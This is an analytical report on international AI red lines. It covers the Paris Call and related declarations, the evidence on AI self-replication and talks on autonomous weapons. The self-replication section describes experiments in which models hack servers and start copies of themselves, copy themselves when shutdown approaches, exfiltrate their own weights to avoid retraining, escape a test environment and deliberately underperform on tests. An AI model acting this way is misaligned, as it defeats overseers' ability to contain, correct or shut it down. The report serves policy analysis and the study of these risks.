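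The Paris Call's signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, a public repository of non-sensitive results, and ways for employees to report dangers without retaliation. Developers agree to build in ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. The Seoul commitments did not mention shutdown. But the Paris Call has no equivalent to the Seoul promise not to develop a system whose risks a company can't contain.

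| Text | Signatories | United States and China | Binding | Number or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | No governments signed | No | None |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Companies from both | No | Each company sets its own |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | United States only | No | Promised |
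| Global Call, September 2025 | Over 300 people and 90 organisations by July 2026 | No governments signed | No | None |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission on the first day | Neither | No | Mentions thresholds without defining them |
| Statement on self-improvement, 24 September 2026 | 22 organisations and 9 individuals by 28 September | No governments signed | No | Asks governments to set one |
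| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 6 or 9 governments, 9 or 10 companies | Neither government, but several US companies | No | None |

### Where each line falls on the path to harm

Red lines can restrict a development practice, a capability, a behaviour or a use. Developers build a system, it turns out to have certain abilities, and then it acts or people use it, perhaps causing harm. The earlier a red line falls in this sequence, the more time people have before harm becomes unavoidable.

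| What the line restricts | Example | Position relative to commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Development practice | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe | Before, because the dangerous system does not exist yet |
| Capability | No system able to copy itself without human help | Before, if people test the system while they can still contain it |
| Behaviour | No system that acts to increase its power unduly | Possibly at or after, because the system has already acted |
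| Use | No AI control of nuclear launches | Before for nuclear launches, less clear for other uses |

Red lines on how AI is developed leave the most time to act, but they are hard to define. Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*, describes recursive self-improvement as AI taking over more and more of the work. A limit on it therefore has to specify how much of the work AI may take over.

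AI systems may already have crossed red lines on capability. In September 2026 Nick Moës of The Future Society and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research organisation, argued that existing models had already shown that they were capable of deception and self-replication. The hacking of Hugging Face may also have crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, but that depends on what counts as a serious financial loss, and the scientists did not give a figure. Coral reefs are in a similar position under the 1.5 °C limit.

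The campaign's example red line on shutdown leaves almost no margin before the AI point of no return, because if nobody can shut down a dangerous system, the world has probably passed that point already. To use this rule in time, people would have to test shutdown while the system still runs on machines they control, and even a successful test would not prove that they could stop copies running elsewhere.

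A red line on behaviour can still serve as a warning if a fairly weak system crosses it first. OpenAI's agents acted in ways the company had not authorised, and people were still able to investigate and respond. With a much more capable system, the first violation might leave no time to respond.

A ban on AI control of nuclear launches takes effect before commitment, because a government can take back control at any time until a launch. With surveillance and impersonation, the forbidden use is itself the harm, so there may be no separate moment of commitment. These harms are a reason to act even without a tipping threshold, as were the heat and crop damage that made up much of the case for 1.5 °C. Mass manipulation could be more dangerous, since it leads to the AI point of no return in one of Kokotajlo's examples. A ban that applies only once such a campaign has begun might come too late.

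The Beijing scientists would rule out AI systems that can help design weapons of mass destruction, while the campaign's example prohibits only deploying such systems. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall the copies, so a ban on deployment applies at the last moment before release becomes irreversible. It also does not address stolen models.

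So far, governments have found it easiest to agree on red lines for how AI is used. The EU's AI Act bans some uses outright, and all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a 2021 recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. But most of these red lines apply late on the path to harm. None of the texts in the first table sets a legally binding red line on capability or development practice.

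### The United States and China

The United States signed the Seoul ministerial statement under President Biden but has declined to sign the statements that followed under President Trump. Vice President JD Vance said at the 2025 Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to regulate AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the November meeting in Paris, but the United States did not sign the declaration, and neither did Google or Meta.

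China took part in the Seoul summit but is not listed among the signatories of the ministerial statement, and it has not signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call. Its position is less hostile than this record suggests. Chinese scientists signed the Beijing statement, and three Chinese companies have joined the Seoul commitments. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the California research institute MIRI, collects official statements, including a call to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. This is one of the few red lines both governments have endorsed, though it is a political understanding, not a treaty.

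Their absence matters more than it would if two large emitters stayed out of a climate agreement. Warming depends on total emissions, so cuts by some countries still help when others refuse. But if a single self-replicating system could cause a catastrophe, one developer outside the agreement would be enough to cause it.

Moës thinks strict laws in a few places can make up for some of this. He said in September that rules in California and the EU push multinational companies to adapt their models everywhere, since training a separate version for each market costs too much. The argument is convincing for products but much weaker for red lines on how companies develop AI, because a company can build a system and use it internally without selling it in any market with strict rules.

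### The end-of-2026 deadline

The organisers of the Global Call chose 2026 because they expected effective action to become harder, both technically and politically. They cite a forecast in which the median expert expected AI systems to be able to replicate and spread across the internet by 2027.

The campaign formally demands an agreement that is in operation by the end of the year, but its suggested next steps are more modest. By the same date, governments could introduce a General Assembly resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a ministerial statement that launches talks on a binding treaty. The organisers think any treaty should include a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent oversight body.

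As of 4 December 2026, 27 days remain before the 31 December deadline. The Call for Control and the Paris Call are the closest governments have come to an agreement, and neither meets even the modest version. In the Call for Control, leaders ask UN members to explore creating an institution. In the Paris Call, the signatories agree to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Neither text lists prohibitions or opens negotiations. A resolution is still possible in principle, but an enforceable agreement by the deadline is not realistic.

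CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks teeth, Stanciuc reports. The call sets no shared limits on risk and falls short of what CeSIA and its partners asked for in September. They wanted auditors to decide what to test and to publish their findings independently, but in the Paris Call developers agree to support outside evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also wanted an independent authority with power to enforce the rules, whereas the Paris signatories rely on standards that national authorities set or recognise. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

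Macron argues for starting with voluntary terms because they can grow into law. In an interview about a parallel charter on protecting children from AI, he said that France would push for European regulation and then urge the Americans, Canadians and others to follow. "We are creating the beginning of a regulation of frontier AI," he said in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). The Paris Call is also open to new signatories, and it brought OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft into a joint text with governments, though the US government stayed out. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states might oversee models in different ways, which a voluntary text can allow more easily than a treaty.

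Climate diplomacy offers some support for this approach. Governments formally adopted the 2 °C limit only a year after the weak Copenhagen Accord, but they already had a number to adopt. In May 2024, ministers in Seoul promised to develop shared thresholds for AI, and two and a half years later the Paris Call still contains none. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to put AI at the forefront of his country's G20 presidency in 2027. The median forecast for self-replication that the campaign cites is also 2027.

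## Self-replication as a red line

The 2027 forecast, like every claim about self-replication, depends on what counts as a copy and where it runs. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had already crossed this red line. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, judged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI systems were unlikely to succeed at replicating themselves in real-world conditions. Both statements can be true, because the Fudan systems copied themselves on a machine that the researchers had given them, while the institute was writing about replication across the internet.

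### Four stages

A complete copy of an AI system needs the model's weights, a program that runs them, and scaffolding (the software that lets a model operate a computer and work through a task). People use "self-replication" for anything from starting one such copy on a spare machine to sustaining a population of them.

| Stage | What the AI system does | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Starts a working copy on a machine that someone has given it | Switch off the machine |
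| Acquisition | Starts a copy on a machine that nobody gave it | Find the machine and clean it |
| Payment | Gets the money to keep rented machines running | Close the accounts or wait for the money to run out |
| Persistence | Replaces copies at least as fast as people remove them | Remove copies faster, if they can |

Persistence is the only stage of self-replication that could commit us to further spread, because at the other stages the copies disappear unless something replaces them. The spread sustains itself once each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before someone removes it, just as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. After that, switching off the original system no longer stops the spread.

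Even if each AI copy makes more than one new copy on average, the world may not have reached the AI point of no return. People could still push that average back below one, for example by securing the kind of machine the copies run on, much as they might cool the planet to save an ice sheet. Ordinary malware has copied itself for decades without getting beyond all control. AI systems might get beyond control if they could find new security weaknesses as fast as people fixed the old ones.

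The theft of a closed model's weights, which comes earlier, is also hard to undo because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. But the stolen weights do nothing until someone or something runs them, so the theft removes an obstacle to the model's spread without making it inevitable.

### The Fudan trials

Google tested its first Gemini models for a related ability it called self-proliferation, using tasks that involved acquiring resources and self-improvement. Agents built on these models were not close to succeeding at most of the tasks, according to the report *Gemini* (2023). The median forecast of 2027 comes from Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluations. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the earliest date in those forecasts was late 2025.

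*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrower task. The researchers built two AI systems on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One used Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters. The researchers told each system to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end.

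The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five, and neither ever refused. The researchers had supplied a machine powerful enough to run the original and the copy together, and each system started in the folder that held its own files. In one failed trial, a system that could not get the copy to start shut down the process running its own model, which stopped the system.

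The team also arranged for a shutdown attempt to trigger the copying, and a copy was still running after the original had stopped. This is evidence that a system could copy itself before being shut down, but not that it would have tried without the researchers' setup.

In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems ten times each. They report that 11 could replicate, including one with a 14-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as the models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters. The study defines self-replication as creating a running copy on a device that the system "has access to", which leaves out most of the process of acquiring computing resources.

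The Fudan researchers presented their results as a challenge to Google and OpenAI, which had reported that their models could complete few of the component tasks. They argue that their own test is more serious in an important respect, because a full copy of a system can go on to copy itself, while an unrelated model that an agent has installed cannot. This is a fair point, but most of the apparent contradiction arises because Google's tasks included acquiring resources, while the Fudan team provided them.

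### Did the systems cross the Beijing line?

The Beijing scientists wrote that no AI system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The researchers in the Fudan trials approved every copy by ordering it. They gave no help during a trial, but they had already supplied the machine, the files and the scaffolding.

If the rule requires both approval and assistance, a system that copies itself unaided has crossed the line even when someone ordered it to, unless providing the machine counts as assistance. The word "able" favours the Fudan claim, since a system that can copy itself on command could do so without anyone else's approval if its owner were careless or malicious. On the most literal reading, then, the systems had crossed the line.

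The Global Call's wording requires only that copying be authorised, so the main Fudan trials, in which the researchers had authorised it, are weaker evidence of a breach. The 2025 study provides better evidence. In some cases, Pan and colleagues observed a system copying itself to another machine without an explicit instruction, after it came across signs that people meant to shut it down.

Read literally, the Beijing line would also prohibit about a third of the systems in the 2025 study, including one that people can already run at home. A ban would come too late to recall those models, and self-replication does little harm while the copies stay on machines that their owners control.

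### Onto someone else's machine

In a May 2026 test, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, instructed language models to break into a second server and start a working copy of themselves there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The researchers built the target servers, gave each a single weakness, and left out the defences a company would normally have.

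| Model | Copied its own weights | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | No | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Yes | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
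| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% took only nine months, from Anthropic's release of Opus 4 in May 2025 to its release of Opus 4.6. But the Claude and GPT models run only on their companies' servers and could not copy their own weights. They instead installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is much weaker at this task than Opus 4.6. The Beijing line covers exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so the highest score in the study is probably not a breach. The 33% for Qwen3.6-27B is closer to one, because that model copied itself.

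The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada, and it spread in turn to servers in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the researchers ended the run after the third copy. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

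These numbers allow a rough estimate of whether such a spread could sustain itself. Air and colleagues found that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a finding that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour and a 6% success rate, a copy that went unnoticed for 10 days would make 240 attempts and leave about 14 successors. It needs only one to sustain the spread, so speed would not be the limiting factor.

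The estimate assumes that every attempt has a suitable machine to attack, which is unlikely. The copies need powerful graphics processors, which few servers on the open internet have. In the experiments, the researchers told the system which server to attack. They think finding machines that are powerful, reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle in the real world.

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who did not take part in the study, comparing the test environments to "soft jelly." He also thinks that sending about 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models. Those places also have the right hardware, so O'Reilly's objection may be weakest where the copies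 could run.

### Paying for machines and surviving removal

Qwen3.6-27B needs one high-end processor, which rents for $1–2 an hour, so each copy would have to earn $24–48 a day to stay on a rented machine. Neither the Fudan nor the Palisade experiments required a system to earn money.

The UK institute's benchmark, RepliBench, comes closer. It breaks self-replication into skills in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining computing resources, copying onto them, and keeping access to them. The tasks include simplified versions of passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

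A system can succeed at separate tasks far more often than at the whole process. If it must complete four steps in a row and succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes all four only about 13% of the time, assuming the steps are independent. The gap was wider in the Palisade results, where Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target server in all 36 attempts but produced a working copy in only two.

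In the summer of 2025, AISI found that models were best at obtaining computing resources and money, and weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. The Palisade results suggest that models have since become much better at copying themselves, at least onto undefended servers. Opus 4.6 gained control about as reliably as Opus 4, but it produced a working copy in most attempts.

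There is much less evidence on persistence. None of the experiments above had people trying to find and remove the copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer scenario that tests how an agent responds to a repeated threat of termination. In it, an automated process periodically shuts down running services to free up resources. A scheduled clean-up is still a much weaker test of persistence than a security team that knows what it is looking for.

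Companies' own documents add a little evidence. According to Air and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that exploited real security weaknesses and escaped its test environment. The incident is evidence about acquisition and about how far developers can rely on test environments to contain their models, but it did not involve copying weights.

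### What a test can show

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) grades 19 studies on how well they measured what they claimed to measure and how far their results would carry over to the real world. It rates the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because the 2025 Fudan study offered weak evidence for it and the original RepliBench study weak evidence against it. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. The paper covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the Palisade results.

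No study in their review scored well on realism. They suggest this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, since no responsible researcher would release a self-replicating system on the internet to see whether it survived. Climate scientists can't test a collapse of the Greenland ice sheet either, but they have records of past warm periods. There is no such record for self-replicating AI, so a red line has to rely on measurements made in a contained setting.

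A system that copies itself onto a test server has the ability to do so, at least under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers made too few attempts. After ten failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 of the attempts it did not refuse, so its true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. Even a rate that low would matter, because a copy that goes unnoticed for days could make hundreds of attempts.

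Failures are even harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. AISI found that some models can deliberately underperform when told to, and that in a few cases models noticed a test and acted differently. It searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models had reasoned about underperforming without being told to and found none, though it says its monitors might miss such behaviour. A low score could therefore mean that a model lacks the ability or is hiding it, but a model that produces a working copy must be able to make one.

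Willingness is harder to test than ability. AISI has seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, but the same would be true if a model behaved well only when observed. Some experiments have produced attempts by giving a model a strong reason to replicate. Air and colleagues cite one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. A model that recognises a test and plays along could also raise these rates.

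### A bad line or a generous margin?

Two years after the Fudan announcement, there is no public evidence of an AI system sustaining itself on the open internet. O'Reilly said in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had even used a locally run language model to spread in this way outside a laboratory. The earliest date in the DeepMind forecasts, late 2025, has passed.

The absence of harm could mean that the red line is well short of the point of no return, but it doesn't prove this, because nobody has estimated how capable a system must be for its copies to spread faster than people can remove them. Scientists can at least give a range for the warming that would make the loss of Greenland's ice sheet irreversible.

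The record since 2024 suggests that copying is a useful early warning. Seventeen months after the first Fudan paper, the Palisade team showed acquisition and copying together in a laboratory. But the Beijing scientists proposed a prohibition, and the line was badly placed for that purpose. It covered widely available models whose copies people could easily switch off, so enforcing it would have banned many models while preventing little harm.

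Leading companies have moved away from treating self-replication as a red line. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally required stricter safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously. Anthropic reduced this trigger to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. Dropping a trigger that fires too early is reasonable if a better one replaces it later, but these changes came while models' measured ability to replicate was rising quickly.

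### A workable wording

IDAIS called for ways to test the red lines "prior to there being a meaningful risk of them being crossed". A workable rule on replication needs a prohibition at the dangerous stage and a measurable trigger below it. The prohibition could read:

> No one may release or operate an AI system that can, without human help, set up working copies on computers its operators did not provide and replace those copies as fast as people remove them. Any AI system able to continue this process counts as a copy.

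This wording settles several of the disputes above. It applies to ability, whether or not someone ordered the copying. It excludes copies on supplied machines. It also covers a closed model that spreads a weaker open one, as long as the weaker model can continue the copying. The AISI report, by contrast, describes self-replication as models making copies without an explicit prompt. That is reasonable to study but a poor basis for a rule, because criminals or hostile governments could supply the prompt.

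Nobody can safely measure persistence in the real world, so the trigger has to be something testers can observe. It could be a single complete success at acquisition and copying in 300 attempts, on an isolated network with ordinary commercial defences. If a system fails all 300, its true success rate at that task is probably below 1%. After a success, the developer would have to keep the weights secure and the system off the open internet until independent evaluators were satisfied with its protections.

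The servers' defences affect where the trigger falls. Several models have already succeeded on servers like Palisade's, which had none, so a trigger that didn't require defences would have been reached by early 2026. Testing a small model would not be prohibitively expensive. Renting two machines at $1–2 an hour each for 300 one-hour attempts would cost $600–1,200, although building a realistic network would cost more.

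RepliBench could give an earlier warning, provided regulators track the weakest of its four areas instead of the average. A high average can hide the one step that still prevents replication, and a rising score in the weakest area is the best sign that this obstacle is disappearing. AISI cautions, however, that a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate or would try to.

Testers should also use a version of the model that does not refuse. Models in the Palisade trials refused inconsistently, and anyone who has an open model's weights can remove its safety training. For the same reason, the tests have to come before a developer publishes the weights or gives the model internet access for internal use.

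A pre-release test measures a system with the tools available at the time. People can later attach better scaffolding to the same weights, and the Palisade researchers expect this to raise success rates. An open-weight model that narrowly passes could be able to replicate a year later, when nobody can recall it. This is the main reason to place the trigger at acquisition, at least one stage before persistence, and to let a single success set it off.

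## Autonomous weapons as a red line

The proposed red line is that no weapon should select and attack people without meaningful human control. Compliance is harder to check in advance than it is for a ban on self-replication, which testers can look for in a laboratory before a developer releases a model. The same drone can comply with a ban on autonomous weapons or break it, depending on its software and orders.

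In August 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". The line they meant was machines targeting humans autonomously (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). They did not ask for a ban on every autonomous weapon.

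### Two tiers of rules

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match for a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activates it chooses only the profile and can't know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, whereas someone who fires a rifle chooses the target, the time and the place. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI. A landmine fits the definition, since a footstep sets it off and nobody approves the explosion.

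In 2021 the ICRC recommended that governments divide these weapons into two tiers:

- **Prohibited.** Weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to apply force against persons.
- **Restricted.** All other autonomous weapons. Rules would limit their targets, the duration and area of their use, and the number of strikes, and would keep them away from civilians. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

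The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the legal reasoning. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. A commander has to make these judgements before activating an autonomous weapon, for every strike it might carry out. That is possible only if the legal status of the targets stays the same until the strike. A warship is a military target all day, but a soldier may surrender or be wounded, and a civilian who takes up arms regains protection after putting them down.

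Buildings can change status too, because a house is a lawful target only while fighters are using it. Suppose, for illustration, that the house has a 1% chance of changing status each hour. After one hour the commander's judgement is almost certainly still right, but after 24 hours the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. This is why the ICRC wants limits on duration and would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature.

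The restricted tier works somewhat like a safety margin around the prohibited one. Its limits could be measured in units such as hours and square kilometres, but the ICRC does not propose any figures. The boundary between people and objects is also not clear-cut, since a weapon that attacks tanks kills the people inside them.

### What counts as human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Governments often use other wording. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and in 2022 a group of 70 countries called for appropriate "control, judgment and involvement".

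The choice between "control" and "judgement" matters because control suggests that somebody can follow the weapon and stop it, whereas a commander can exercise judgement once, before the launch, and then leave the weapon alone. Under a standard of judgement, a drone that hunted soldiers for three days could be acceptable if the commander had thought carefully enough beforehand.

A human is always involved in an attack, so the dispute over autonomous weapons is about how much that person must know and be able to change. The ICRC itself rejects talk of weapons "making decisions" and holds that a human always decides to attack. Verdict, a technology news site, describes a report that separates three kinds of control: limits on the weapon, limits on the environment in which people use it, and supervision. An inspector could check these conditions more easily than "meaningful" control, but governments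 would still have to agree how much of each is enough.

Some definitions of autonomous weapons are so narrow that a ban would cover almost nothing. In a 2018 position paper, China described the weapons that concerned it as ones that nobody can stop once they have started and that can evolve beyond human expectations, and few armies would want such weapons.

A person can approve every target but contribute very little to the decision. According to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), the Israeli army used AI to help compile target lists in Gaza. Such software falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because a human still chooses to attack. An officer who approved each name within seconds would formally satisfy the rule.

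Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicted this kind of argument. He told Defense One (2021) that if the ICRC's recommendations gained support, the debate would turn to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable". In November 2026, diplomats were still arguing over whether to negotiate a treaty at all.

### What armies already use

Autonomous weapons in the broad sense are common. Warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and some tanks have similar defences. Certain loitering munitions, drones that circle until they detect a target, also fit the ICRC's definition. In 2019 the ICRC observed that existing systems were generally used against objects, for defence, in areas with few civilians, and under human supervision. In a newer paper it describes typical use in much the same way, but warns that armies are developing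 offensive systems and swarms, adding AI to targeting, and widening the range of targets.

There is much less evidence that a machine has chosen a person to attack. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which it described as able to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had selected and killed anyone by itself. According to Keaten, the UN and the ICRC had still not confirmed any battlefield use of "killer robots" when they made their August 2026 appeal. The ICRC has said that autonomous weapons are already in use, but it was referring to a much wider group that includes missile defences and mines.

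Drones in the Russia-Ukraine war come closest to this red line. Qubit describes semi-autonomous models in which AI takes over for the final approach. The ICRC does not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon if a pilot has locked it onto a target, but does if the drone loses that target behind smoke and picks another that looks similar. Someone on the ground could not tell the two strikes apart. Ukraine's ground robots mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, and Keaten reports that efforts to arm them have had limited results.

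Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how much a human was involved in a particular attack. The world might therefore cross the red line on autonomous weapons without anyone being able to say when, even ten years later. By contrast, scientists know how they will confirm that warming has passed 1.5 °C.

### Twelve years of talks

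Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so a single member can block a new rule. In 2019 the members affirmed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that human judgement is essential, but they did not agree on a specific prohibition.

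In October 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The UN General Assembly took up the subject that December, with a resolution expressing concern about the weapons, and has voted on it every year since:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

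The United States voted for the first two and against the third. In October 2026, 163 countries in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. These resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one without giving up any weapon.

The CCW made some progress in September 2026, when its members agreed on a non-binding framework text, which The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a breakthrough. The text set out elements of a possible agreement but left open whether that agreement would be binding. Guterres and Spoljaric had renewed their appeal on 25 August, and they saw the CCW's review conference in November as the clearest path to a treaty.

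The conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Halfway through the week, 98 countries supported such an instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. They made up about three-quarters of the membership, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and it failed.

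The members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The conference's Swiss president told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down". Nakamitsu is right that the members had never before agreed to draft an instrument. But the 2026 deadline has not been met, and the only new deadline is for finishing a text that may be voluntary.

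### The case against a ban

Opponents' first argument is that existing law is enough. Russia has long taken this position, and the United States has often stressed that the laws of war already govern every weapon. The ICRC agrees that these laws apply, but replies that governments differ over what they require of autonomous weapons and that a shared rule would settle the disagreement.

In a 2018 paper for the CCW, the United States argued that autonomy could also protect civilians, for example through more accurate strikes and munitions that destroy themselves if they miss. This is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, and the ICRC's restricted tier would allow those that attack military objects under supervision. It is a much weaker argument for weapons that target people, because a person's legal status can change and accurate sensors don't solve that problem.

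India voted against the 2023 resolution because it wanted to keep the subject within the CCW and avoid a parallel process. Countries that have the technology take part in the CCW, and a treaty without them might bind only countries with nothing to give up. However, each of them can veto an agreement there.

The hardest objection to answer is that a country giving up these weapons could lose a war to a rival that secretly keeps them. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers' reluctance to move first has prevented the complete elimination of landmines and held back nuclear disarmament. A breach might be only a few lines of software, and no government has yet shown how inspectors would verify a ban on autonomous targeting.

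### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 this argument arose in a contract dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War. Their agreement was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the right to use the model for all lawful purposes and gave the company until 27 February to agree.

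Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private company dictating how the armed forces make operational decisions. This objection is serious because voters can remove a government but not the managers of a software supplier. It is also a reason to set the limit in law, since the alternative to a contract clause was a department policy that officials could change.

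On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

Anthropic's line was weaker than the ICRC's, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people no matter how reliable they became. Amodei's objection would disappear once the systems were reliable enough, so his position is closer to an if-then commitment than a red line. Anthropic's line also bound only one of the department's suppliers. Hours after the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it included safeguards on the same subjects.

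### Blinding lasers and landmines

The ICRC argues that the most successful weapons bans came before armies had used the weapon. Its main modern example is the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers. The technology was close to the battlefield by then, as a Chinese company was offering a portable laser weapon at arms fairs and the US Army was developing one. The protocol prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but armies may still use lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distance.

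By contrast, armies had used landmines for decades, and millions were already in the ground, when CCW members adopted restrictions in 1980. In 1996 the members added rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could stay active. Most governments still thought this was too little, so in 1997 they went outside the CCW, where no single country could block them, and agreed to ban anti-personnel mines completely. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ICRC reports a vast decrease in victims since then.

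| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Weapons that target people autonomously, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use before a ban | No | Yes, for decades | Not confirmed, apart from mines |
| What the rule forbids | Lasers designed to blind | Mines that a person sets off | Striking a person without human intervention |
| Evidence of a breach | The weapon and the eye injuries | The mine | Software settings and records |
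| Where governments agreed | CCW, by consensus | A separate treaty | No agreement, CCW talks to 2028 |

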